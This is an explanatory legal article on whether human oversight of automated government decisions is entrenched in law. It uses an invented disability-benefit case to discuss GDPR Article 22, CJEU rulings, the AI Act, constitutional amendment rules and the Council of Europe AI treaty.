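# Constitutional protection of human oversight over automated state decisions

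## What entrenchment and human oversight mean

Governments use software to grant and stop benefits, assess taxes, score people for risk and award contracts. Human oversight is the power of a responsible person to understand, correct or stop an automated system or its decisions. Many governments have rules that protect this power, such as a right to have an official review a decision, or a duty on the agency to supervise its system. Most of these rules are in ordinary legislation, which the next parliament can rewrite. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law, for example by requiring a supermajority or a referendum. A few oversight rules are in constitutions, or in international law that a national parliament cannot override. Some lawyers and politicians want more of them there because they expect later majorities to remove human checks to save money.

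### One stopped payment

In an invented case, Joan Pettifer has multiple sclerosis and lives on a disability benefit. The agency that pays her uses software to compare claimants' files with payroll records. The software matches her with another Joan Pettifer, who shares her birthday and works full time in a warehouse, and gives her file a fraud score of 0.91. Any score above 0.80 stops payment, so she receives nothing on the first of the month. A letter gives the reason as "change in circumstances".

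This is an automated state decision, one in which software makes or largely determines a public authority's decision about a person or firm. It is also a solely automated decision if no human had a real influence on the outcome, which is the test in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Suppose a clerk pressed "confirm" on Joan's file. He confirmed 400 files that day, spending a little over a minute on each, and has never pressed anything else. This is nominal oversight, human approval that exists on paper but does not affect the outcome, so the decision is still solely automated. Agencies have a reason to keep such a clerk. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of how organisations advertise human involvement, describes how an exemption for systems in which a human played a role created an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person did.

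A more diligent clerk might open the file and read the neurologist's letter, but still believe the payroll match. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Trained people do this too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 1999 research in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was there. Joan gets the same letter from either clerk, but the first clerk needs time and the authority to refuse, while the second already has both and needs some reason to doubt the system's recommendation.

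Joan can write to the agency and ask for a human review, in which a person re-examines a decision a machine has already made. This review is often available only on request. Two newer kinds of right might also help her, though they focus on her data. If the agency had used readings from a headband that tracks her fatigue through her brain activity, she could look to neurorights, which are proposed or enacted rights protecting brain activity and the data drawn from it against intrusion. In some Swiss cantons she could invoke digital integrity, a constitutional right that extends the protection of body and mind to a person's digital life.

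### Four things a person can do

"Human in the loop" can describe almost any of these arrangements, so it helps to ask what happens to Joan's benefit when the responsible official is off sick. A person is a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and a switch if the process runs by default and they can only interrupt it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws the same distinction. Engineers have long ranked automation by levels. At level five of one such scale, the computer acts if the human approves, while at level six it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. If the official is absent, Joan's benefit continues at level five and stops at level six.

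Joan is best protected when an official must decide each case. Her benefit continues while someone checks her file and notices that the warehouse worker has a different social security number, and she need never learn that the software made a mistake. But a requirement for approval delays whatever decision it applies to, so if it also covers new claims, the first payment waits until an official is available. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a model that ranks households for humanitarian aid, handles this with a one-sided rule: the system may build a queue for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own." *Data Governance* rates approval of every decision as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as the number of cases grows, with a clerk confirming, for example, 400 files a day.

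Review on request protects Joan only to the extent that she manages to ask for it. She has to understand the letter and meet the deadline while still paying the rent. Baum and Laux distinguish a check on a decision from a check on future decisions by whether the person can step in before the output takes effect, however long that takes. If the agency keeps paying until the reviewer has finished, review protects Joan nearly as well as a prior decision would. If the money stops first, the reviewer can only repair the damage. Either way, other claimants with the same false match who never write in don't benefit from Joan's review.

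A supervisor of the running system watches totals rather than individual cases. If she sees that stops have tripled in the week since the payroll link went live, she can turn the link off. That would help Joan and everyone in her position, without Joan having to do anything. But the supervisor would miss Joan's case if it were one of thirty bad matches among 50,000 good ones. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires this kind of oversight. According to *AllotNet*, the Act classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, and Article 14 requires effective human oversight of them. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, disregard, override or reverse them, and intervene. This duty applies to the system, however, and does not in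 itself give Joan a new decision on her own file.

Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for people in this position, who are systematically prepared and able to step in to reduce the risk substantially. On their account, a clerk who presses "confirm" is in the loop but oversees nothing, and good supervision from outside may protect people better than perfunctory approval. They are surely right about that clerk, but whether the argument holds for Joan depends on whether a supervisor would see an error like hers. They also warn against giving both jobs to one person, since someone whose click keeps the process moving is part of it and poorly placed to criticise it. Where an agency has no choice, they recommend that a second, independent person review the overall pattern.

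Oversight can also come from whoever set the rules, including the choice of 0.80 and the decision that a name and a birthday were enough for a match. A minister or agency head can change those choices and has to defend them in parliament. This gives Joan a better matching rule next year and a person to hold responsible, but no help in the month her money stops. *Data Governance* calls this position "over the loop" and finds that it scales well but detects individual harm late. Such oversight also needs a record of what the system did, not only of what it predicted. Baum and Laux add a condition that agencies could easily fail to meet. Setting limits in advance counts as control over a live system only if the person can go back, inspect the results and revise the limits; otherwise, the limits are merely part of the design.

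An agency can combine these forms of oversight. *Data Governance* suggests matching them to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions that involve large sums or vulnerable people. A disability claim would seem to qualify for individual approval.

### Where a state can fix the rule

If a state promises Joan that no disability benefit will stop until an official has examined the file, how far she can rely on that promise depends partly on who can withdraw it.

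A legislature normally changes all its laws by the same procedure. Barber (2016), in *Why entrench?*, holds that any harder procedure for one area of law needs a justification. Perry (2015), in *Entrenching and Undercutting*, summarizes the three forms of harder procedure that Barber identifies. Lawmakers may have to express the change in a particular way, deliberate for a set time, or win wider agreement, among themselves or from outside bodies.

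An executive directive has no such protection, because the minister who signs it can withdraw it at any time without a vote in parliament. In Germany, Article 86 of the Basic Law, the country's constitution (available in English on Legislationline), lets the Federal Government issue general administrative provisions for federal agencies where no statute provides otherwise. A statutory instrument under Article 80 is slightly more secure, because a minister can issue one only if a statute authorises it and specifies its content, purpose and scope. In the United States, a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing another.

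An ordinary statute takes a parliamentary majority. In Britain, both Houses and the monarch normally approve it, though the Parliament Act 1911 lets the Commons and the monarch legislate without the Lords on most subjects. In Germany, the Bundestag, the elected chamber, adopts the law. Some laws also need the consent of the Bundesrat, where the governments of the federal states (the Länder) vote. The Bundesrat can only object to other laws, and a majority of the Bundestag's members can override the objection. If the Bundesrat objected by two thirds, the override also takes two thirds. In the US, a bill needs a majority in each house of Congress and the president's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto.

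EU regulations such as the AI Act are ordinary law for the EU, which can amend them by its normal procedure. The Commission proposes a change, the European Parliament votes by simple majority at first reading, and the Council, where national governments sit, needs the support of 55 per cent of the member states representing 65 per cent of the population. A single national parliament cannot override a regulation, because national courts must set aside any statute that conflicts with it. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above regulations. It has the same legal value as the EU's treaties, so changing it takes the agreement of all 27 governments and ratification in all 27 states. The Charter is the standard example of a quasi-constitutional rule, a rule outside a national constitution that ordinary national legislation cannot override.

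National constitutions vary in how hard they are to amend. Under Article 79(2) of Germany's Basic Law, an amendment needs two thirds of all members of the Bundestag, currently 420 of 630, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, 46 of 69. Under Article 79(1), only a law that expressly changes the constitution's text can amend it. A benefits act that conflicts with the constitution therefore leaves it unchanged, even if the act passes with a two-thirds majority. Under Article V of the US Constitution, two thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, or the legislatures of two thirds of the states can call for a convention to propose one. Three quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must then ratify it, so any thirteen states can block an amendment.

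The strongest form of entrenchment is a clause that no majority can amend. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into Länder, their part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. A new clause on human decisions would not get this protection automatically. Another two-thirds majority could delete it, unless the judges held that it followed from human dignity. Article V of the US Constitution has a narrower rule that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Article V also shielded the slave trade from amendment until 1808.

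Britain has no higher tier of law that is harder to change. The UK Parliament's page *Parliament's authority* explains that Parliament can make or end any law and that no Parliament can pass laws its successors cannot change. *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty* (Young, 2023) concludes that a two-thirds rule in an Act of Parliament does not bind anyone who can repeal the Act. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, for example, let the Commons call an early election by a two-thirds vote, which MPs did in April 2017 by 522 to 13. In autumn 2019, according to the House of Commons Library, the government failed three times to reach two thirds, then obtained its election through a new Act. The Institute for Government notes that this Act needed only a simple majority, plus passage through the Lords. Parliament could bypass a two-thirds rule protecting Joan's right to a human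 decision in the same way.

The nearest British equivalent is the "constitutional statute", a status courts give to some Acts. A later Act must use clear words to repeal one, because merely contradicting it is not enough. If the promise to Joan were in such a statute, it would probably survive a later power to "suspend payments by any suitable means", but a power to suspend them by software "notwithstanding" the earlier Act would override it. Young notes that it is often unclear how courts decide which statutes qualify.

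### Hard to change, and enforceable in court

People usually want a constitution to be hard to amend and enforceable by courts against the legislature. A country can have either feature without the other. Germany and the United States have both, since amendments require majorities of two-thirds or three-quarters and judges can refuse to give effect to a statute that breaks the constitution.

Young describes how, while Britain belonged to the EU, its judges disapplied Acts of Parliament wherever they conflicted with EU law. This power was not entrenched, since Parliament had granted it by ordinary statute and later ended it the same way. The Human Rights Act 1998 gives the courts less power. Judges must read legislation compatibly with the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights as far as they can, and where they cannot, they may declare it incompatible. A declaration can put considerable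 political pressure on the government, but the legislation stays in force. Joan's benefit would therefore remain stopped even if a judge found that the statute under which she lost it violated her rights.

The Dutch constitution is entrenched, but judges cannot enforce it against statutes. An amendment must pass both houses of parliament and then, after a general election, pass both again by two thirds. Yet Article 120 forbids judges to assess whether statutes comply with the constitution. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Nieuwe Handreiking constitutionele toetsing* (2026), a letter from the interior minister to the Dutch Senate, confirms that the ban still applies and explains its limits. Judges may test lower regulations and individual decisions of public bodies against the constitution, and statutes against fundamental rights in European and international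 law. So if the Dutch constitution guaranteed Joan a human decision and her agency had ignored that guarantee on its own initiative, a court could annul the stop. If a statute had ordered the agency to let the software decide, the constitutional guarantee would not help her in court, and her lawyer would have to rely on the EU Charter or the European Convention.

The ban is itself entrenched. One attempt to loosen it began in 2002, passed its first round in 2008 and lapsed in 2018 before it came to the two-thirds vote. The present government is preparing another attempt, which would let every judge test statutes against the constitution's classic rights, roughly the freedoms that protect individuals from the state. Judges could then test statutes against a clause on human decisions only if its drafters placed it among those rights, not if they wrote it as a rule about how the administration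 organises its work.

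## Article 22 GDPR and the rights behind it

If Joan Pettifer lives in the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR protects her whatever her own constitution provides. It prohibits, in principle, decisions about people that software makes alone, and her parliament cannot simply override it because the GDPR is an EU regulation. But Article 22 also lets a parliament authorise such decisions on certain conditions, and agencies that automate decisions usually rely on that permission.

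### Where the rule comes from

In 1974 *Le Monde* reported on SAFARI, a French government project to link ministries' files on each citizen using a single number. The outcry led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing a ruling that assessed a person's conduct on an automated profile of that person. Administrations and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as their sole ground. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. Joan's fraud score would probably have counted as a profile, so a French agency in 1978 would have needed another ground to stop her money.

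The EU took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. The article covered decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate a person, for instance their creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Its exceptions let companies automate decisions in the course of a contract, and let states automate any decision that a law authorised, as long as that law protected the person's legitimate interests. The exception for states, which matters most to benefit claimants, is more than thirty years old. A directive works only through the laws that each state passes to carry it out, so Joan's protection would have depended on her own country's version.

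The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, replaced the directive with a regulation that people can invoke directly. It kept the exception for decisions authorised by law, added one for consent, and introduced a right to obtain human intervention, where the directive had mentioned only arrangements for putting one's point of view. Its main clause no longer requires the processing to evaluate the person. National data protection authorities have since given the example of a speeding fine issued on camera evidence alone, which involves no assessment of the driver's character. On that reading, a payroll match is enough for the clause to apply, even without a fraud score.

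### The article, paragraph by paragraph

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) split paragraph 1 into three conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Joan plainly faces a decision, and losing a statutory benefit is a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. A firm that loses a public contract because software ranked its bid last has no claim under Article 22, since the GDPR protects only natural persons.

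Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word causes the difficulty. The data protection authorities, then organised as the Article 29 Working Party, interpreted it in guidelines revised in 2018. Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A clerk who only presses "confirm" fails this test, but a diligent clerk who reads the file seems to pass, even if he trusts the machine too much. The guidelines do little to address that overreliance.

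As Baum and Laux observe, lawyers widely read Article 22 as a demand for a human in the loop, which differs from the oversight that the AI Act requires. An agency can therefore satisfy either rule while failing the other. If a clerk really decides each case, Article 22 does not apply, even if nobody monitors the overall results. An agency may meet its oversight duty under the AI Act by having a trained supervisor who monitors those results and can shut the system down, but each individual decision is still solely automated.

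In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that paragraph 1 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This settled a dispute among lawyers over whether it was a ban or only a right that a person had to assert. If Joan's agency has no valid exception, it breaks the law on the day the payment stops, and a regulator can act even if she never complains.

Two of the three exceptions in paragraph 2 hardly fit a benefits agency. A decision may be automated if it is necessary for a contract, but Joan has no contract with the agency. It may also rest on explicit consent, but the GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where a public authority holds the power, and Joan could hardly refuse. The agency needs the remaining exception, which covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided that the same law lays down suitable measures to protect the person. The preamble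 names the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which a legislature may authorise such decisions.

National parliaments have used the permission in different ways. Since 2017 Germany's Social Code has let a benefits agency issue a fully automated decision if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. The agency must still take account of relevant facts that the claimant reports and the automatic procedure would miss. Germany's general rule for public administration is stricter, and allows full automation only where a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or latitude of judgement. Article 40 of the Dutch law implementing the GDPR broadly exempts automated decisions that are necessary for a legal obligation or a public task, but not those based on profiling. A Dutch agency could probably rely on it to calculate Joan's benefit from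 her recorded income, but would need a more specific statute for a score that predicts whether she is cheating.

Each of these laws passed by an ordinary majority. A parliament can therefore let software stop disability benefits without amending the constitution or the EU treaties, as long as the law includes adequate safeguards. How much Article 22 protects Joan depends largely on what those safeguards must contain.

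Paragraph 3 guarantees at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's view and to contest the decision. By its wording, it applies only to automated decisions based on a contract or consent. Where a law authorises the decision, paragraph 2 requires "suitable measures" and leaves the legislature to choose them, so a government could once argue that good statistics and a complaints form were enough. The CJEU ruled out that argument when it held, relying on the preamble, that the measures in an authorising law must include at least the same three rights, along with sound statistical methods, steps to correct inaccuracies and protection against discrimination.

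The judges read Article 22 as guaranteeing Joan human review of an authorised decision if she requests it, but not as requiring an official to intervene before the agency stops her payment on the basis of the score. National procedural law determines whether the agency must keep paying her while she waits.

Paragraph 4 may help Joan more than most claimants. It forbids automated decisions based on specially protected data, including health data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest. Joan's agency could reply that it compared only names, birthdays and wages. But her file exists because she has multiple sclerosis, and the CJEU held in 2022 that data revealing such a fact indirectly also count as sensitive. If the fraud score draws on the type of benefit she receives, the agency will probably need a statute that meets paragraph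 4's higher standard.

### The rule for police and prosecutors

If the agency passes Joan's name to investigators as a suspected fraudster, a different law applies. The police, prosecutors and other bodies that deal with criminal offences fall under Directive 2016/680, which has its own counterpart to Article 22. Article 11 of the directive requires states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides at least a right to human intervention. The directive thus included in 2016 what the CJEU had to read into Article 22 seven years later. Article 11 also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, with no exception for authorising laws.

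In other respects Joan is worse off. The right to contest the decision appears only in the preamble, not in the article itself. The directive's right of access leaves out the logic behind an automated decision, which a claimant can demand under the GDPR. Because this is a directive, she must usually rely on whatever her own parliament enacted. It is also uncertain when an automated flag becomes a decision. A freeze on her bank account surely qualifies. Her place on a list of 300 people whom an officer may or may not call could be only a preparatory step, unless the officer simply works through the list. The CJEU has said more about what a human check of automated hits must involve in its 2022 judgment on passenger data, C-817/19.

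### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA gives German banks a score estimating how likely a person is to repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a negative assessment of her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase data she believed was wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and the banks made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse sided with the company. OQ then went to court in Wiesbaden, and that court referred the question to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

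SCHUFA's defence had worked in 2014, when Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a score was not an automated decision if a human still had to decide on the basis of it. That court was applying the national rule implementing the old directive. Under the GDPR, however, the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, the bank refused in almost all cases where the score was too low.

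Much of the judges' reasoning concerned a gap in protection that SCHUFA's reading would have opened. If only the bank made a decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the bank, which generally does not know how the score was calculated. SCHUFA, which does know, would have no duty to explain it to her because it had only taken a preparatory step. Any organisation could then avoid Article 22 by outsourcing the calculation.

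Governments divide work the same way. Suppose a national fraud bureau computes Joan's score of 0.91 and her own agency acts on it. If the reasoning about banks also applies to governments, the bureau has made a decision about her, needs a law that authorises it, and must explain it to her. The Wiesbaden court doubted whether the German statute on scoring could authorise such decisions, because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden judges, but added that any authorising law must also respect the GDPR's general principles, including accuracy and a lawful basis for the processing. A statute that only lets an agency "use risk scores" may therefore provide no legal basis for producing them.

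SCHUFA also changes the position of the diligent clerk. The 2018 guidelines focus on whether the clerk had power, skill and all the data, while the judgment focuses on how often the outcome follows the score. If clerks stop payment in 398 of 400 flagged cases, they draw strongly on the score, however carefully each of them read the file. This makes automation bias legally relevant without anyone having to prove what a clerk was thinking.

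The test is blunt, though. Clerks may follow a score almost every time because they defer to it, or because they have checked it and it is usually right. A follow rate of 99.5 per cent is consistent with either. The CJEU set no percentage and did not discuss what a bank employee would have to do for the decision to become hers. An agency with an accurate system and conscientious staff could find its scores prohibited because no statute authorises them, while one with a poor system whose staff often overrule it might fall outside the rule. This result makes some sense, since staff who often overrule the system are at least deciding, but it means that a court applying SCHUFA measures the score's influence and learns little about the quality of the decisions.

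It is also debatable how far the ruling applies within a single authority. The judges warned of circumvention where three parties are involved, whereas an agency that scores its own claimants has all the information it needs to explain its decisions. An Austrian case suggests that national courts will not treat this difference as decisive. The Austrian employment service planned to sort jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work, and its advisers could depart from the result. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020, and a court lifted the ban. In December 2023, within weeks of SCHUFA, the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back for the lower court to examine whether the predicted group actually determined how advisers treated people. If that approach holds, Joan's agency cannot rely on the mere presence of a clerk to avoid Article 22, whether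 it bought the score or produced it itself.

### What the agency must explain

The letter to Joan gives "change in circumstances" as the reason. The CJEU examined how much more explanation a person can demand in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The credit company told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her showed good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay the 10 euros. The Austrian authorities ordered the company to explain its assessment, the company claimed trade secrecy, and CK was still trying to enforce the order years later.

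Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Commentators had long argued over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because that phrase occurs only in the preamble. The CJEU held that Article 15 does grant such a right. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The judges argued that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively use their right to contest it.

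The Court of Justice held that an explanation must be concise and intelligible to the person concerned, so neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step in detail is enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse a failure to explain. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

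Joan could solve the problem with a phone call if the agency told her, "We stopped your payment because a payroll record shows a person with your name and date of birth working full time. Without that record, your score would have been 0.12." This explanation requires no mathematics, and the agency already has all the information in it.

However, the payroll record belongs to the other Joan Pettifer, who has rights over her own data, and the agency may have bought the software from a supplier that regards the scoring rule as a secret. The CJEU ruled that in such a conflict the data controller must submit the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot settle the matter in advance, and the CJEU held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian provision that excluded access as a rule whenever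 it would compromise a business secret.

The duty to explain applies only if the decision counts as automated under Article 22. An agency that can show that an official really decided Joan's case may avoid it, and she can then rely only on the ordinary duty to give reasons under national administrative law. Even when the duty to explain applies, the explanation helps Joan only if she acts on it. She will learn from it that her file contains the wrong record, but she still has to get someone to remove it.

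### What would outlast Article 22

The Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, and Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records that Articles 22A to 22D have already replaced it in Britain. A claimant in Joan's position would therefore want to know which of her protections rest on the EU Charter and would survive such a change.

Under its Article 51, the Charter binds national authorities only when they implement EU law, and disability benefits are mostly a national matter. Joan's case falls under EU law because her agency processes personal data under the GDPR. If the EU deleted only Article 22, this would still be true, and the Charter would still bind the agency. If the EU repealed the whole GDPR without replacing it, claimants like Joan would lose much of the Charter's protection. Although the Charter ranks above the GDPR, its reach in such cases depends on the GDPR,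 so putting a right in the Charter does not fully secure it.

Article 8 of the Charter is the obvious candidate for the right behind Article 22. It guarantees the protection of personal data and requires fair processing for defined purposes, a legitimate basis in law or consent, access to one's data, the correction of errors and supervision by an independent authority. It does not mention automated decisions. The omission is unlikely to be accidental, because the EU proclaimed the Charter in 2000, when Article 15 of the directive was five years old, and the drafters drew on that directive. But one could also argue that because Article 8 was modelled on the directive, it includes the directive's main guarantees.

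Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a German data protection reference, connects Article 22 closely with Article 8 and with human dignity, on the ground that a person should not become the mere object of a machine's decision. The case law so far gives this view only modest support. In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU cited Article 8 as the right that the GDPR serves, and Article 47 when discussing what a court may disclose. In SCHUFA, it relied entirely on the regulation and its preamble. The court did not hold in either judgment that the ban on solely automated decisions, or the right to human intervention, follows from the Charter.

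Article 41 looks closer to Joan's complaint. It guarantees good administration, including a right to a hearing before an adverse measure, access to one's file and a duty on the authority to give reasons. Its text covers only the EU's own institutions, and the CJEU has held that claimants cannot invoke it directly against a member state. But when states act within EU law, unwritten general principles impose similar duties on them, so Joan could probably still object that the agency stopped her money without hearing her first. However, an agency could meet these duties without employing anyone, because software can send the warning letter, read her reply and write out the reasons. The drafters, working a generation ago, had no reason to specify that an official must do so.

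Under Article 47 of the EU Charter, anyone whose EU rights an authority has violated must have an effective remedy before an independent tribunal. This right would remain even if Article 22 GDPR were changed. It also protects access to an explanation, because claimants cannot argue against reasons they do not know. But it brings in a person only at the end of the process, when a judge hears the case, which for Joan may be eighteen months after the rent fell due.

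Article 52(1) of the Charter offers Joan's best argument for something more. Any law that limits a Charter right must respect the essence of that right and be necessary and proportionate. Article 23 of the GDPR applies the same test to national laws that restrict Article 22 and the other rights of data subjects, including for aims such as taxation and social security. If a state let software stop disability benefits based on a name and a birthday, with no human intervention before a lawsuit, a court could find this disproportionate, since checking a social security number takes a minute and a claimant whose benefits are wrongly stopped can lose her home. The argument works well for Joan because the error in her case is gross and easy to catch. It would be much weaker against a system that rarely erred, and it depends on judges accepting that the law limits a Charter right.

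Without Article 22, Joan would very likely keep her rights to see and correct her data, to be given reasons, to be heard and to go to court. Judges would have to work out from general principles whether she could still have an official reconsider the decision. She would lose the general prohibition, and with it the requirement that a statute authorise the automation before it starts.

### The treaties of the Council of Europe

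Two further instruments come from the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and also produced the European Convention on Human Rights. Its 1981 data protection treaty, Convention 108, had no rule on automated decisions. A 2018 protocol adds one. Article 9 of the amended treaty, known as Convention 108+, gives everyone a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having their views taken into consideration". It also gives them a right to learn the reasoning behind processing when the results are applied to them.

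The protocol requires less than Article 22. An agency complies if it invites Joan's comments and actually considers them, and the text does not specify that a person must read them. Like Article 22, the protocol makes an exception for decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. It needs 38 ratifications to take effect among the states that have accepted it, and it was still several short in 2025. It is mainly useful outside the EU, in countries with nothing like Article 22 in force.

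The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce its text. States must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, but need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Article 14 requires them to give affected people enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" an AI system. This wording is broader than that of Article 22 GDPR and would cover the diligent clerk without the reasoning in SCHUFA. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights, and the drafters gave human review, before or after the decision, as an example.

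The treaty does not, however, create a right to a human decision. Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" without specifying who or what does the overseeing. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists audits, technical standards, regulators and impact assessments as possible forms of oversight, and says that states "are encouraged" to ensure effective mechanisms that include human oversight. States must provide remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations already require them. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal article on the treaty's scope, argues that its principles can guide the development of human rights standards. That seems the most realistic hope for the treaty, because a judge at the European Court of Human Rights could use the treaty's Articles 8 and 15 to interpret an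 older right more fully, even though Joan could not sue under them.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Ukraine, but only one ratification (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). That was the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council, so three member states must still ratify, and so must one more signatory of any kind. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately.

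Ratification has changed little inside the EU, and its institutions did not intend it to. The Commission proposed carrying out the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other existing EU law, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025). If the treaty comes into force, it will still rank above that law, because agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions. Article 14 would then prevent the EU legislature from removing every means of contesting an AI-assisted benefit decision, unless the EU withdrew from the treaty. The legislature could still remove the official who reviews Joan's file if it left her another effective way to complain.

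## Constitutional clauses on AI and digital integrity

Without Article 22, judges would have to derive Joan's right to a human decision from Charter articles that never mention automated decisions. A state could make this unnecessary by writing the right into its own constitution, but very few have come close. Portugal has had constitutional rules on computers since 1976. Two Swiss cantons have adopted a right to digital integrity, while voters in a third rejected a right not to be judged by a machine. The Greek government has proposed a clause on AI, Chile's 2021 amendment protects brain activity, and a proposed amendment in California would reserve certain public offices for humans. How much any such clause would help Joan depends on whom it binds, what it forbids, and whether a judge could apply it before parliament passed further legislation.

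### Portugal's rules on computers

Portugal adopted its constitution in 1976, two years after the fall of a dictatorship whose political police had kept files on citizens. Article 35 gave all citizens the right to know what computerised records held about them and why, and to have the data corrected and updated. It banned the use of computers to process data on political convictions, religious faith or private life, except for statistics that identified nobody. It also banned the state from giving citizens a single national number. France, where the SAFARI project had raised similar fears about state records on citizens, passed its own law almost two years later, as an ordinary statute.

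Although the article is entrenched, a two-thirds majority in parliament loosened its ban on processing sensitive data in 1997. The ban now has exceptions for express consent and for processing under a statute that guarantees non-discrimination. The article binds more people than most constitutional rights do, because Article 18 applies it directly to both public and private bodies. In Portugal, Joan could invoke it against the benefits agency and also against a company that supplied the payroll data.

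In April 2022 Portugal's Constitutional Court relied on Article 35 of the constitution, among others, to strike down rules that made telecom companies keep every customer's traffic and location data for a year. One objection was that the law did not require companies to store the data in the EU, where an independent authority would check its use. Another was that the police did not have to notify the people whose data they had obtained.

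But Article 35 regulates data, not decisions. Joan could use it to find the warehouse worker's record in her file and have it removed, which would be enough in her case. It would not help a claimant whose data were correct but whose score was unreasonable, and software could still stop payments. The ban on a single number may even harm people like Joan. If the payroll and benefits files had shared one, the agency could have told the two women apart. The drafters feared a common number because it makes files easy to link, but agencies can still link them by details such as name and birthday, and they make more mistakes that way.

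### Geneva and Neuchâtel

The idea of digital integrity comes from Alexis Roussel, a former president of the Swiss Pirate Party. In Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*, he argues that digital rights should rest on our status as people, whereas data protection law treats us more like owners of data. He hopes this would "reverse the burden of proof". A person harmed by an agency would then complain about the harm, without having to reconstruct how the agency had misused their data.

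Geneva was the first canton to adopt a right to digital integrity, though without any rule on the burden of proof. Its parliament passed Article 21A of the cantonal constitution in September 2022, and about 94 per cent of voters approved it in June 2023. Grand Conseil de Genève's *Loi constitutionnelle modifiant la constitution de la République et canton de Genève* (2022) gives everyone a right to the protection of their digital integrity. This covers, among other things, security in the digital space, an offline life, a right to be forgotten, and protection against abusive processing of data linked to one's digital life. The canton may have personal data processed abroad only where the protection there is adequate. It must also promote digital inclusion and support Switzerland's "digital sovereignty".

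Article 21A mentions neither automated nor human decisions. The word "notably" leaves its list of rights open, so a judge could read in a right to a human decision, but nothing in the text favors that reading.

The Geneva clause binds the canton and its municipalities. Zuber-Roy and Vanek (2022) report in *Rapport de la commission des Droits de l'Homme* that officials told a committee of the Geneva parliament that fundamental rights protect individuals from the state, so the clause would not protect them from the large technology companies. One official added that Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court had accepted only one fundamental right, equal pay for men and women, as directly binding between private parties. A left-wing member proposed adding a right to effective control over one's own data and protection against its commercial exploitation. The officials answered that existing law already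 covered most of this, and that the canton should not make promises it could not keep. The final text does not include his amendment.

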